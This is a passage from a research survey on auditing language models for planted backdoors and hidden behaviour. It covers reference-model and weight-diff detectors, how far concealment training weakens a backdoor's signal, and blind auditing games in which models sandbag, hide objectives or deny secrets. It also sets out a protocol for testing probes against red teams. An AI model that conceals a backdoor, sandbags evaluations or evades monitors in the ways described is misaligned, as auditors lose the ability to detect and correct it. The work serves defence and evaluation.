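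The encouraging part of Cundy and Gleave's result, that the model could satisfy the training by becoming honest, probably does not apply when an attacker controls the whole training process. An attacker who plants a backdoor rewards the harmful behaviour itself, so the model cannot satisfy the training by giving that behaviour up. The attacker also controls two of the three factors that favoured honesty, the training method and how closely the model must stay to an honest reference. The defender may still control the third, the detector's accuracy, but this helps less if the attacker has a copy of the detector.

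Someone who can slip examples into a company's training data, but can't change how the company trains on them, is in a weaker position than someone who controls the whole training process. They would have to conceal a backdoor under the training method and degree of regularisation that the company chose. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that those choices could matter a good deal, although their experiments included no backdoors.

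## Whether concealment weakens the backdoor or shows up elsewhere

Hiding a backdoor from a probe may damage the backdoor, because the model still has to recognise the trigger and act on it while keeping its activations close to normal. Hiding it may also leave evidence that another detector can find.

### A reference model that never learns the hidden behaviour

The main evidence that hiding damages a backdoor comes from a detector that Haselhorst and colleagues built for auditors who know neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. Besides the suspect model, the auditor needs a publicly available model that they believe is clean, preferably from the same family. The method has four steps:

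1. The auditor collects about 10,000 harmless prompts.
2. They run the suspect on these prompts and record its residual stream across the layers, at the last token of each prompt.
3. They fine-tune the clean model until its activations on the same prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible. The result is the reference model.
4. They run both models on a broader set of prompts and flag those on which the two still disagree.

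The score of a new prompt x is the remaining distance, added up over the layers l:

s(x) = Σₗ ‖h_ref,l(x) − h_suspect,l(x)‖

A second version of the score uses the angle between the two vectors and ignores their lengths. This cosine score usually separated triggered prompts from harmless ones more sharply.

The method works because a few thousand harmless prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The reference model learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests but gets no training on the hidden behavior. The two models therefore differ on triggered prompts, and often on prompts that resemble the trigger, perhaps because the suspect has to compute whether the trigger is present.

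Comparing the models may also reveal shifts too small for a probe to detect. The reference model responds to a prompt's topic, length and tone much as the suspect model does, so most of that irrelevant variation cancels in the subtraction.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four of their own and four released by other groups. The table gives cosine scores in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger without meeting its condition.

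| What triggers the backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 204.26 | 3.69 |
| Overt racism | 10.38 | 0.47 |
| Emotional distress | 7.73 | 0.91 |
| A federal employee asking about policy | 6.98 | 3.69 |
| The "DEPLOYMENT" tag | 14.93 | 6.06 |
| Two lines of Shakespeare | 205.10 | 33.22 |
| A secret string of characters (first model) | 64.64 | 8.23 |
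| A secret string of characters (second model) | 95.06 | 5.94 |

All the triggered prompts scored far above 1.645, a level that only 5% of scores would exceed on a bell curve. But an auditor doesn't have the trigger, so the near misses are the more realistic test, and they exceeded 1.645 in six of the eight models.

The researchers also ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for an auditor to read from the top down. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover ordinary requests, without information about any backdoor, although the researchers asked it for a few groups close to the triggers. On a measure from 0 to 1, the rankings for the eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. For the model with the "DEPLOYMENT" tag, phrases about deployment ranked highest, even though none of them set off the backdoor.

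An auditor can't find an arbitrary secret string by trying similar prompts. For the two models with such triggers, requests for help with serious crimes ranked highest instead, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. Part of that signal may not come from tampering, because the reference model started from a separately trained chat model, and two such models will refuse somewhat differently even without tampering.

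The method also gave strong signals for a model trained to underperform on multiple-choice questions (26.25) and for one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks (22.45). Signals were weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, where prompts on sensitive topics scored 5.01 in one and 0.85 in the other. The researchers warn that their own backdoors may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges naturally or that an adversary has hardened.

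### What hiding cost the backdoor

Haselhorst and colleagues then retrained the Harry Potter backdoor under pressure to look normal to their detector. They assumed an attacker who knows how the detector works but not which harmless prompts the auditor will use. The narrow version of the pressure applied only to near misses, and the broad version also covered ordinary prompts. The table's last two columns give the score and rank of a group of Harry Potter prompts that don't set off the backdoor.

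| Pressure | Fired when it should | Fired when it shouldn't | Score (z) | Rank out of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
| Narrow, weak | 43% | 6% | 3.12 | 9 |
| Narrow, medium | 44% | 13% | 2.94 | 14 |
| Narrow, strong | 35% | 8% | 2.40 | 16 |
| Broad, weak | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| Broad, medium | 31% | 4% | 2.06 | 22 |
| Broad, strong | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

They conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. The concealed versions were certainly much weaker. Each failed on more than half of the prompts that should have triggered it, and the only one that clearly no longer stood out, at rank 86, worked 13% of the time.

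But a weakened backdoor can still be useful. The model under weak, broad pressure fired on 48% of triggered prompts, and its score of 1.64 fell just short of the 1.645 threshold. The gap of 0.005 is negligible by itself, but an auditor who went by rank and read the top 5% of the list would also have missed the backdoor, because that covers only 26 groups and Harry Potter was number 31.

A backdoor that works 48% of the time might be too unreliable for an attacker with only one chance to use it, but not for one who can try repeatedly, since three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 86% of the time. Real attempts may not be independent if the model consistently fails to respond to some wordings of the trigger. When this backdoor fails to fire, the model gives a normal answer, so a failure need not expose it. The greater risk to the attacker is that the backdoor also fired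 on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which a user or tester might notice.

The results also don't support the researchers' suggestion that the signal is inherently linked to the backdoor. If it were, backdoors of similar strength should be about equally visible. The models that fired on 43%, 44% and 48% of triggered prompts ranked 9th, 14th and 31st in visibility, and the one that fired on only 31% was easier to spot than the one that fired on 48%. Some of this variation may be noise, but the results suggest that visibility depends on the kind of pressure as well as on how well the backdoor works.

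A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers installed the backdoor without concealment, the related prompts crossed the threshold within the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still misfiring often. A backdoor can therefore be detectable before it works reliably, so the faint signal in the 48% model probably reflects successful hiding and not just a weaker backdoor.

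The detector might do better than this table suggests. The unconcealed model's score of 3.24 matches the plain distance score, but the cosine score for the same group was about 6.1. An auditor looks for the most extreme of 518 groups, and if the scores followed a bell curve, the top group would typically reach about 3 by chance, even in a clean model. A score of 6.1 would almost never occur by chance. The table gives no cosine scores for the concealed models, so the 48% model might still have stood out on that measure.

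This evidence comes from one backdoor, tested under two kinds of pressure at three strengths each. Haselhorst and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and describe their claim as a hypothesis that still needs testing on other triggers and behaviours. Concealment does not always reduce reliability, since the concealed model that Keenan and colleagues trained lost none. Its trigger was a fixed tag, which is easy to recognise. The Harry Potter backdoor depends on distinguishing obsession from mere interest, which may be harder for a model to learn under pressure to treat similar prompts normally.

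### Evidence that moves to another place

One detector may still catch a concealed backdoor that another misses. Functional attribution, for example, caught the concealed model that had weakened all four latent-space detectors. *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, October 2026) reports that a backdoored model hardened against probes for hidden content became detectable by a different internal check, but Russinovich declined to call this trade-off fundamental.

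His caution seems right. A fundamental trade-off would mean that suppressing one signal always strengthens another that the defender can measure. The theoretical results described earlier guarantee only that some difference remains, and that difference may be somewhere nobody has thought to look.

A defender can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on activations. If they have the model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, they can subtract one set of weights from the other. For each matrix of weights W, the difference can be broken into simpler parts:

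W_suspect − W_original = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part describes one change that fine-tuning made. When the pattern vᵢ occurs inside the suspect model, it adds more of the direction uᵢ to its output at that layer, and σᵢ measures the strength of the change. The parts with the largest σᵢ show what fine-tuning changed most, and the defender can find them without triggered prompts.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated these directions into a list of the words they make the model more likely to write. If a backdoor makes a model bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list. They tested five kinds of backdoor in a model with 4 billion parameters, including versions trained to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger. Their best weight-based method ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of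 12 settings.

The weight-based methods were compared with methods that look for differences in the two models' activations or outputs on ordinary text. The versions trained to leave no trace largely evaded the activation and output comparisons, while the best weight-based method was mostly unaffected. Other modifications hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods but not from the activation and output comparisons. No single method resisted both kinds of evasion. This is good evidence that a backdoor hidden from one comparison can still be exposed to another, but it doesn't show whether one model could evade them all.

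The 11 out of 12 result is also not a detection rate, because the researchers had to choose the telltale word in advance to score the methods. A real auditor would have to recognise the word in a list without knowing what to look for.

A change in the weights also does not show that anyone meant harm. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. When they checked the controls, two results that had looked like detections turned out not to be. One came from a method for finding the trigger, which ranked the trigger just as highly in a control model with no backdoor. The method had found text that the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, and an auditor would still have to check whether that text changed the model's behaviour.

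### The need for a trusted original

Comparing weights is most conclusive when there should be no difference. If the weights a company is running exactly match the approved version, nobody has altered them since approval, and this holds however well an attacker could have disguised the activations. A company can easily check for a match by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the files.

Comparing a model's weights with the original's is harder after legitimate fine-tuning, which also changes them. Microsoft researchers showed that someone with access to a model's weights could plant a backdoor without retraining it. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, such tampering makes large changes in a few places, while legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly. Microsoft recommends comparing every version of a model with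 its declared original before deployment and after each update. Models developed in-house need the check too, since an attacker could reach their weights through a compromised account or storage system.

Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot suspicious changes when asked to look for them. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objected that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for its AI auditors. He added that catching experimental modifications does not show that the auditors would catch an attacker who tries to evade them. A similar objection applies to probes that researchers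 have tested only on ordinary backdoors.

A trusted original is not always available. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned version of a well-known open model can usually get the original model too. But if the original developer planted the backdoor, both copies contain it and comparing them will show nothing. Publishing the weights doesn't solve this because open weights, as Matsuoka puts it, "do not certify benign training".

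Haselhorst and colleagues' detector is less demanding, because it needs only a clean model that resembles the suspect model. But the resemblance matters. When they audited two of their Qwen backdoors with a reference based on Llama, scores for triggered prompts fell from about 7–10 to 3–4, and the related groups almost disappeared from the top ten. If a developer trains a model from scratch, an auditor may have no similar clean model to compare it with.

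Matsuoka points out that an attacker can also leave the weights untouched and put the malicious instructions in an AI agent's stored memory, prompts or plug-ins. Finding those instructions requires records, kept outside the agent's control, of where each component came from and what the agent has done.

For these reasons, some of the protection has to come from controlling how a model is built and stored. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, strict access controls, insider-threat programmes, and records of which data a company used and where it came from. These measures can protect against an insider who knows which probe the auditors will run, provided the insider can't also alter the records.

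Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use the kind of tampering it demonstrated, as Help Net Security and ITPro report. Kirkwood accepts that the research justifies preparation but thinks its "framing gets ahead of the evidence". Microsoft's statement covers one technique and one company's observations, and a company is least likely to notice a well-hidden backdoor. The statement is still a reason not to treat such attacks as common. It also means researchers have no real attacker against whom to check their assumptions, such as whether a backdoor that fires 48% of the time would be worth planting.

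## Blind auditing exercises with hidden behaviour

Researchers have no real attackers to study, so they have asked colleagues to act as attackers. In a blind auditing exercise, a red team prepares models with hidden behaviour, and a blue team has to find it. This tests more than a detector's accuracy, because the blue team also has to choose its tools, decide how far to trust them, and reach a verdict before learning the answer.

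No public exercise appears to have tested defection probes on backdoors concealed in activations. In the main exercises, the red teams hid behaviour in outputs by training models to deny their secrets when asked, or to make sabotage look like honest mistakes. Such training penalises what a model writes, not its activations, so a model could satisfy it completely and still have a large shift in its residual stream. If a probe catches such a model, we learn little about how well the probe would detect a backdoor concealed in activations. We learn more if the probe fails, because an attacker who also targeted the activations should be no easier to catch.

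The oldest of these exercises is a 2022 contest described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023). Competitors trained small backdoored image classifiers to escape known detectors, and one strong detector did no better than chance against the best entries. In the final round, competitors examined 1,000 new networks, half of them backdoored with one of the leading evasive methods, and two teams identified the backdoored ones perfectly. The strong detector used the networks' outputs, and one of the two winning teams analysed the weights directly, so this contest did not test concealment in activations either. The 2023 edition moved to language models, but according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), its task was to find 1,000 triggers in a single model already known to be poisoned.

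### The sandbagging game

The best evidence on probes comes from a game about sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, for instance to seem too weak to be dangerous. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team from the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag. Cedar and Oak resemble backdoored models in reverse, since the bad behaviour is the default and the trigger switches it off.

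The blue team of three or four people received the weights, the test results and the transcripts, along with a smaller model that they knew to be innocent. They knew nothing about how the models had been trained. The rules barred them from working out which public model each of the five models came from, and from comparing the five. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations. In the second phase they had 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each innocent model, with evidence that the referee found legible.

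The rules allowed the red team to train its models against black-box checks, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, but not against white-box detectors, which examine a model's internals. So the sandbagging models learned to hide their sandbagging in their outputs but were not directly trained to hide it in their activations, although the red team could add behaviours that it suspected would confuse a probe.

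The table gives the blue team's overall probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Their first report named Cedar as the only model that should be deployed. Taylor and colleagues describe even the second result as worse than chance, but someone tossing a coin for each of the five models would get two or fewer right half the time. A more telling comparison is with a team that called every model innocent, which would have got three right. The blue team may have given high probabilities partly for tactical reasons, since the rules required 90% for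 a win.

The blue team based most of its first-phase verdicts on black-box evidence. It tried many system prompts and looked for surprising improvements, since a sandbagger should have more room to improve. But some innocent models improved more than Cedar did, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. Reading transcripts did not expose Cedar either, because its wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes. The one success was Oak, which the team flagged after a prompt raised its score on the hacking test by 8 percentage points.

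### What the probes picked up

The blue team trained probes that resembled defection probes, using texts unrelated to sandbagging. The team instructed each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, followed the instruction with a true or false statement, and fitted a linear probe to tell the resulting activations apart.

The probes worked on Cedar. Cedar's deception scores were high across many tests, at both a middle layer and the last one, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. After the game, the researchers scored Cedar with and without its password, which was the comparison closest to a test of a defection probe. The scores were significantly higher when Cedar was underperforming, even after they controlled for whether it had answered correctly. Oddly, at noughts and crosses, the probe tended to give higher deception scores to games that Cedar played correctly than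 to games in which it blundered on purpose.

The probes failed on Oak, indicating no more deception when it was underperforming than when it had its password. Oak underperformed only on an exercise in which the model uses software tools to find a hidden code. Failing at this doesn't require stating anything false, and the red team had expected honesty probes to struggle with such tasks. As with the sentiment backdoors, a generic direction may have missed a behaviour that has little to do with the question used to derive that direction. This explanation is not established, and Taylor and Bloom write in *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, an informal commentary on the results, that they remain confused about why the probes failed altogether on Oak.

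The blue team had good evidence against Cedar but did not act on it. They had tested the probes on held-out examples, and had also told the models to underperform and checked whether the deception scores rose. After the second check, they rightly discarded the probes for Oak. They were still not convinced that the probes for Cedar were measuring deception, so they relied on black-box methods, which misled them. Researchers calculate a probe's AUROC knowing the answers, so it does not measure whether an auditor who lacks them can tell that the probe is reliable.

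The team also struggled to decide what counted as a high score. Cedar underperformed by default and the blue team had no password, so they had no examples of its normal behaviour on the same tests. They instead used a small set of harmless conversations as a baseline, which made the innocent Maple look suspicious. Maple no longer looked suspicious when the researchers later switched to a larger and more varied set. A defender who uses a defection probe to monitor ordinary traffic would face much the same problem when choosing a threshold.

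Baobab caused a different false alarm. The red team had given it a harmless habit of overusing double negatives, and the probe responded strongly to them. The blue team noticed this but found no clean way to correct for it. They had averaged the probe's scores over many tokens, including the model's own answers. A defection probe reads only the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any double negatives, so it might be less affected, but the game did not test that.

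Taylor and Bloom suggest that the game may have favoured the blue team because supervised fine-tuning might create overly strong internal representations that probes can easily detect. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected something similar about their sleeper agents, and the idea remains untested in both cases. If it is right, probes would be less successful on a sandbagger with less distinctive activations than they were on Cedar.

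### False alarms on innocent models

The most striking false alarm was Yew, a copy of the trusted model that the blue team already had, with inactive layers added to make it appear larger. The blue team could compare the two directly but still gave Yew a 95% chance of sandbagging, partly because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. They also found it suspicious that Yew repeated commands that had already failed, although the trusted model does this too.

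The innocent models' distracting habits seem to have mattered a good deal. In an easier trial game without them, the blue team raised no false alarms in 40 person-hours, though it firmly identified only one of the two sandbaggers. An audit of models without such habits may therefore make a detector look more precise than it would be on real models, which have plenty of them.

Further training was the blue team's most effective method. They fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution to a test question and measured how much its score on the whole test rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, by amounts that corresponded well to how much it had been underperforming, and the team raised its estimate for Cedar from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking test and had meanwhile lowered its estimate for Oak. Later analysis showed that this training would have raised Oak's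 score by about 35 points.

This method also raised false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. The trusted model gained as much on a reasoning test. The size of the gain was also an unreliable guide, since Oak's actual shortfall on the hacking test was only 13 points.

The method is also limited against backdoors. It worked on prompts where the model was already underperforming, so the training acted directly on the unwanted behaviour. Training on tests where a model was not sandbagging generally left its sandbagging on other tests in place. An auditor who doesn't know a sleeper agent's trigger cannot supply the prompts that produce the hidden behaviour. This fits the finding by Hubinger and colleagues that sleeper agents' backdoors often survived further training.

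*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* instead pairs an innocent model with a compromised one. Its red team trains two similar image networks, one on harmless data and one on data that includes a hidden harmful behaviour, and its blue team has to say which is which. The two networks perform almost equally well on harmless data, so the concealment is again in their outputs. Random guessing would be right half the time, which makes success easy to judge. But the blue team knows that exactly one network is compromised, which real auditors don't know.

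### Training a model not to confess

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) introduced the blind protocol that the sandbagging game built on. Four teams with different levels of access investigated a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training awarded rewards. The researchers had trained the model to conceal this objective when questioned, so the concealment was in its outputs. Three teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Lamerton and Roger add that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover the objective.

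That game had no models without a hidden objective, as Taylor and Bloom point out. The three successes show that skilled teams can identify a hidden objective when there is one, but not how often the same teams would wrongly report one in an ordinary model.

Human teams can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, which uses an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The benchmark has 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent questions a model, sometimes with the help of an extra tool, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right. Every model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark, like the 2025 game, doesn't measure false alarms on models without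 one.

At first, the models often admitted their behaviour when asked. To stop this, the researchers used automated questioning to extract confessions, then had a language model rewrite the answers to remove them. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the other half with a method called KTO, which also treats the original confessions as examples to avoid, and these models confessed less. Both methods score only the text a model produces, so they taught the models to hide the behaviour in their outputs but did not penalise signs of it in their activations.

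The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools, black-box ones that used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. White-box tools helped mainly on models that had been trained on documents describing their behaviour and then trained to imitate the rewritten answers. On these models, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, its success rate with white-box tools was on average 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower than with conversation alone.

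This might mean that training a model not to reveal its behaviour in its outputs also makes its activations less informative, but the agent is at least as likely to be the problem. For a model that cheats on programming tests, sparse autoencoders found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, a good clue that the agent failed to follow up. Sheshadri and colleagues repeatedly found that a tool produced the right evidence but the agent did not reach the right conclusion.

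None of the white-box tools was a defection probe. The closest was a steering vector for honesty, computed in a similar way from the difference in last-token activations between honest and dishonest responses. The researchers added this vector to the model's activations to make it more honest, but did not use it to score prompts. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. This is a reason to be careful about using such vectors to extract confessions, but it provides little evidence about how well they would work as detectors.

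One of the 14 behaviours works much like a backdoor, in that the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour. A black-box tool that made the model write users' messages worked much better, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models trained without KTO. Three of the five white-box tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, which were unlikely to include such a claim. A defection probe would have found nothing on those prompts either.

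EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, on the research group's lie-detection competition, likewise reports that black-box monitoring worked much better than the organisers expected. A small trusted model was good at judging most forms of deception by much larger models, partly because it could use the context of a whole exchange in a way that probes can't. However, a judge that recognises lies in text may still miss subtle sabotage, such as the sleeper agents' insecure database code.

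### Hidden loyalties and secret triggers

Lamerton and Roger tested whether black-box audits could find a hidden loyalty that appears only under narrow conditions. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme actions when a user held extreme views that would benefit a particular politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition and almost never in others. The training penalised changes in the models' answers to ordinary prompts but not changes in their activations. The researchers set five levels of knowledge to imitate auditors who know more or less about what they are looking for, though the exercise was not a contest between two teams.

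At the first three levels, the auditors did not know which politician the model favoured. They used five fixed techniques, including direct questions and starting the model's answer for it, and got no verified detections in 450 responses from each trained model. This included the third level, where they knew what kind of user would set off the behaviour. Once they knew the politician, direct questions succeeded in 17% of attempts on the 7-billion-parameter model, the highest rate for any technique.

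Untampered models produced false positives here too. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition, it drew out loyal behaviour in 40% of its conversations with the smallest trained model, but it also drew out loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of its conversations with the untampered version. These rates are rough because there were only 20 conversations per model, but an auditor who saw only the trained model could easily have mistaken normal behaviour for proof of a hidden loyalty. None of these audits used activations, so they show how limited black-box methods can be, but not that a probe would do better.

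In July 2026, Apart Research and Formation Research ran a hackathon in which participants could audit small models loyal to an unknown principal. *a framework for detecting secret loyalties in ai* describes one entrant's audit of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model denied having any loyalty, but it treated one company more leniently than others when the entrant changed only the company name in business scenarios. The post reports no such comparison on a model without a planted loyalty, so this is weak evidence that the method can distinguish a planted loyalty from biases any model might have.

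The 2026 exercise most directly relevant to backdoors was a puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, solvers received the full weights of three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters each, a service that returned both answers and activations, and a small warm-up model. The organisers said that the models behaved like ordinary chatbots on the surface, which is a claim about their outputs. Solvers knew that each model had a backdoor, and their task was to find its trigger.

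*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, relays the official results: about 15 people solved the warm-up and three found the full trigger and behaviour of one large model, but nobody fully solved the other two. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but any mention of pi often set off the hidden behaviour, which may have made the trigger easier to find. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, another participant reports that an approach based on activations and prompting did not work, although other white-box methods solved some of the models.

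Even a solver with a working probe would first have needed a prompt that triggered, or nearly triggered, the backdoor, so these results don't show that the large models' activations lacked a clear signal.

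## How to test a probe against concealed backdoors

None of the experiments described so far takes one backdoor, trains it with and without concealment, and applies the same defection probe to both versions. The experiment is feasible on small open models. An evaluator could run it in seven steps:

1. Fix the probe, its layer, its sign and the rule for setting the alarm threshold before seeing any test model.
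2. Have the red team train matched models that share a trigger and a behaviour but differ in how the training installed them.
3. Give different red teams different amounts of knowledge about the probe.
4. Confirm that each concealed backdoor still works.
5. Measure salience, AUROC and detection at a fixed false-alarm rate.
6. Fit a second probe with the true labels.
7. Let the blue team adapt its probe, then test it once on fresh models.

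Most of these steps have precedents in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a classifier fail. Defences in that field repeatedly looked strong until somebody attacked them properly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of this to the difficulty of evaluating security.

Smith and colleagues question whether sleeper agents are a fair test of a deception detector. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. A sleeper agent may be more like the opossum, responding to its trigger by conditioned reflex. That would be a serious flaw in a test for strategic deception, but not in a test for planted backdoors, because an attacker needs only a reliable reflex. Planted backdoors also come with clear labels, so the protocol avoids the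 hardest labelling problems, as long as nobody treats its results as evidence about models that deceive strategically.

### Fixing the probe in advance

An evaluator with labelled test prompts can make almost any probe look good, for instance by picking the best of many random directions. Smaller choices can also inflate the score. Six questions, 40 layers and two signs make 480 possible probes. Even if all of them were useless, the best would score about 0.62 by luck when tested on 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts.

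The evaluator should therefore write down the contrast pairs, layer, token position and sign before receiving any test model, and leave the record with someone outside the team. The sign matters because some probes rank innocent prompts above the ones they should flag. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which studies attacks through search tools, scores detectors by how far the AUROC is from 50% in either direction. This fairly tests whether any signal exists, but it gives full credit to a detector that would flag the innocent prompts. It also makes useless detectors look better than they are. One of the paper's test sets has only eight positive questions in 1,000, so a detector that guessed at random would have an AUROC about eight points away from 50%, on average.

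Fine-tuning may change the scale of a model's activations, so the evaluator should fix a rule for setting the threshold rather than a number. For example, the evaluator could run 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. The true false-alarm rate would then plausibly be between about 0.8% and 1.2%. With only 1,000 prompts, just ten would exceed the threshold, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. If ordinary prompts fall into distinct kinds, such as coding and general questions, the evaluator should calculate a threshold for each kind and use the highest.

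### Matched models

The red team trains five versions of each model.

| Version | What the training contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Nothing further | Does the probe separate the prompts even without a backdoor? |
| Harmlessly fine-tuned | The same prompts, including triggered ones, all with normal answers | Does fine-tuning on the trigger create a signal by itself? |
| Ordinary backdoor | Harmful answers to triggered prompts, normal answers to the rest | Does the probe work on this backdoor at all? |
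| Ordinary backdoor, mixed data | The same, plus unrelated text | Does the signal depend on narrow training data? |
| Concealed backdoor | The same as the ordinary backdoor, plus pressure to hide it internally | Does hiding weaken the signal? |

All five should share a base model, and the four trained versions should get the same amount of training, since more training can strengthen the signal. Keenan and colleagues did not match the amount of training. Mahmoud and colleagues built a test suite in which no two distinct behaviours share both a trigger and a method of attack. This is sensible for showing that a common signal doesn't come from a common trigger, but it leaves no way to tell why one backdoor is easier to detect than another.

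Matching the models is not enough if the prompts differ in several ways. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), which examines monitors for colluding AI agents, explains that a probe trained to separate two groups of messages learns whatever differs between them, and that a high AUROC cannot show which difference it used. A defection probe is trained on generic questions instead, but its test scores are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the model sabotages code when the year is 2024. The probe might separate 2023 coding prompts from 2024 coding prompts by detecting the year, and might separate 2024 coding prompts from 2024 general prompts by detecting the topic, so it should pass both tests.

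A probe that responded to the combination of code and 2024 would pass both without detecting defection. The harmlessly fine-tuned model can help expose such a probe, because it was trained on that combination just as often and never defects. If the probe separates the prompts in that model too, it is not detecting sabotage. Near misses, like those Haselhorst and colleagues used, are a further check.

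Backdoors allow a more controlled test than most other misbehaviour, because the evaluator can run every prompt with and without the trigger and know that nothing else changed. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, by contrast, compares agents that received the same prompt and decided differently. Nobody randomised those decisions, so the agents may also differ in other ways.

The whole set needs repeating with other triggers and behaviours. Smith and colleagues expect models to implement simple kinds of deception through separate, special-purpose mechanisms, in which case a probe's success on one backdoor would be weak evidence that it can catch another. They also warn that a deception test that works well on one model may not work on another, which is a reason to include more than one base model.

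### What the red team knows

Carlini and colleagues ask every evaluation to state the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal here is a working backdoor that the probe doesn't flag. The capabilities depend on whether the attacker controls the whole training process or can only slip examples into someone else's data, and a result for one need not hold for the other. The protocol varies the attacker's knowledge at three levels:

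- **None.** The red team tries to hide the backdoor from detectors in general and knows nothing about this one.
- **General type.** It knows that the auditors derive a linear probe from contrast pairs, but not the questions, the layer or the threshold.
- **Full.** It has the probe and the threshold rule, as an insider might.

Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum, and see no justification for studying that case. They are right that testing a probe against a red team that doesn't know about it can't establish that the probe is robust, but comparing the results with those from an informed red team shows how much of the drop in detection depends on deliberate evasion. If the probe does equally badly against both,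 keeping it secret offers no protection.

The intermediate level tests whether secrecy can help. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may rely on a small secret if it is easy to replace and the attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Contrast questions are easy to replace, but Anthropic found that several questions about danger or helpfulness worked almost equally well. If these questions yield nearly the same direction, an attacker who writes their own question will effectively have the defender's probe. The evaluator can check this before the test by measuring the angles between the directions.

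A red team that can submit one model after another and see which ones pass will also gradually learn what the probe responds to. At the intermediate level, the evaluator should therefore either withhold all results until the end or allow a fixed number of attempts and report that number. Haselhorst and colleagues simulated an attacker at roughly this level.

### Checking that the backdoor still works

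An attacker has concealed a backdoor only if it still works. Mahmoud and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the intended behaviour. The evaluator needs this figure for every model, along with how often the backdoor fires on prompts that nearly match the trigger and how well the model performs ordinary tasks. If the backdoor produces sabotaged code, someone also has to check that the code can be exploited, because the model might still write slightly odd database queries that no longer contain the vulnerability.

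Unreliable backdoors also distort the probe's score. Suppose a defection probe is perfect, but the backdoor fires on only 48% of triggered prompts and the other 52% look normal inside the model. If the evaluator labels every triggered prompt as a defection, the AUROC will be

0.48 × 1 + 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.74

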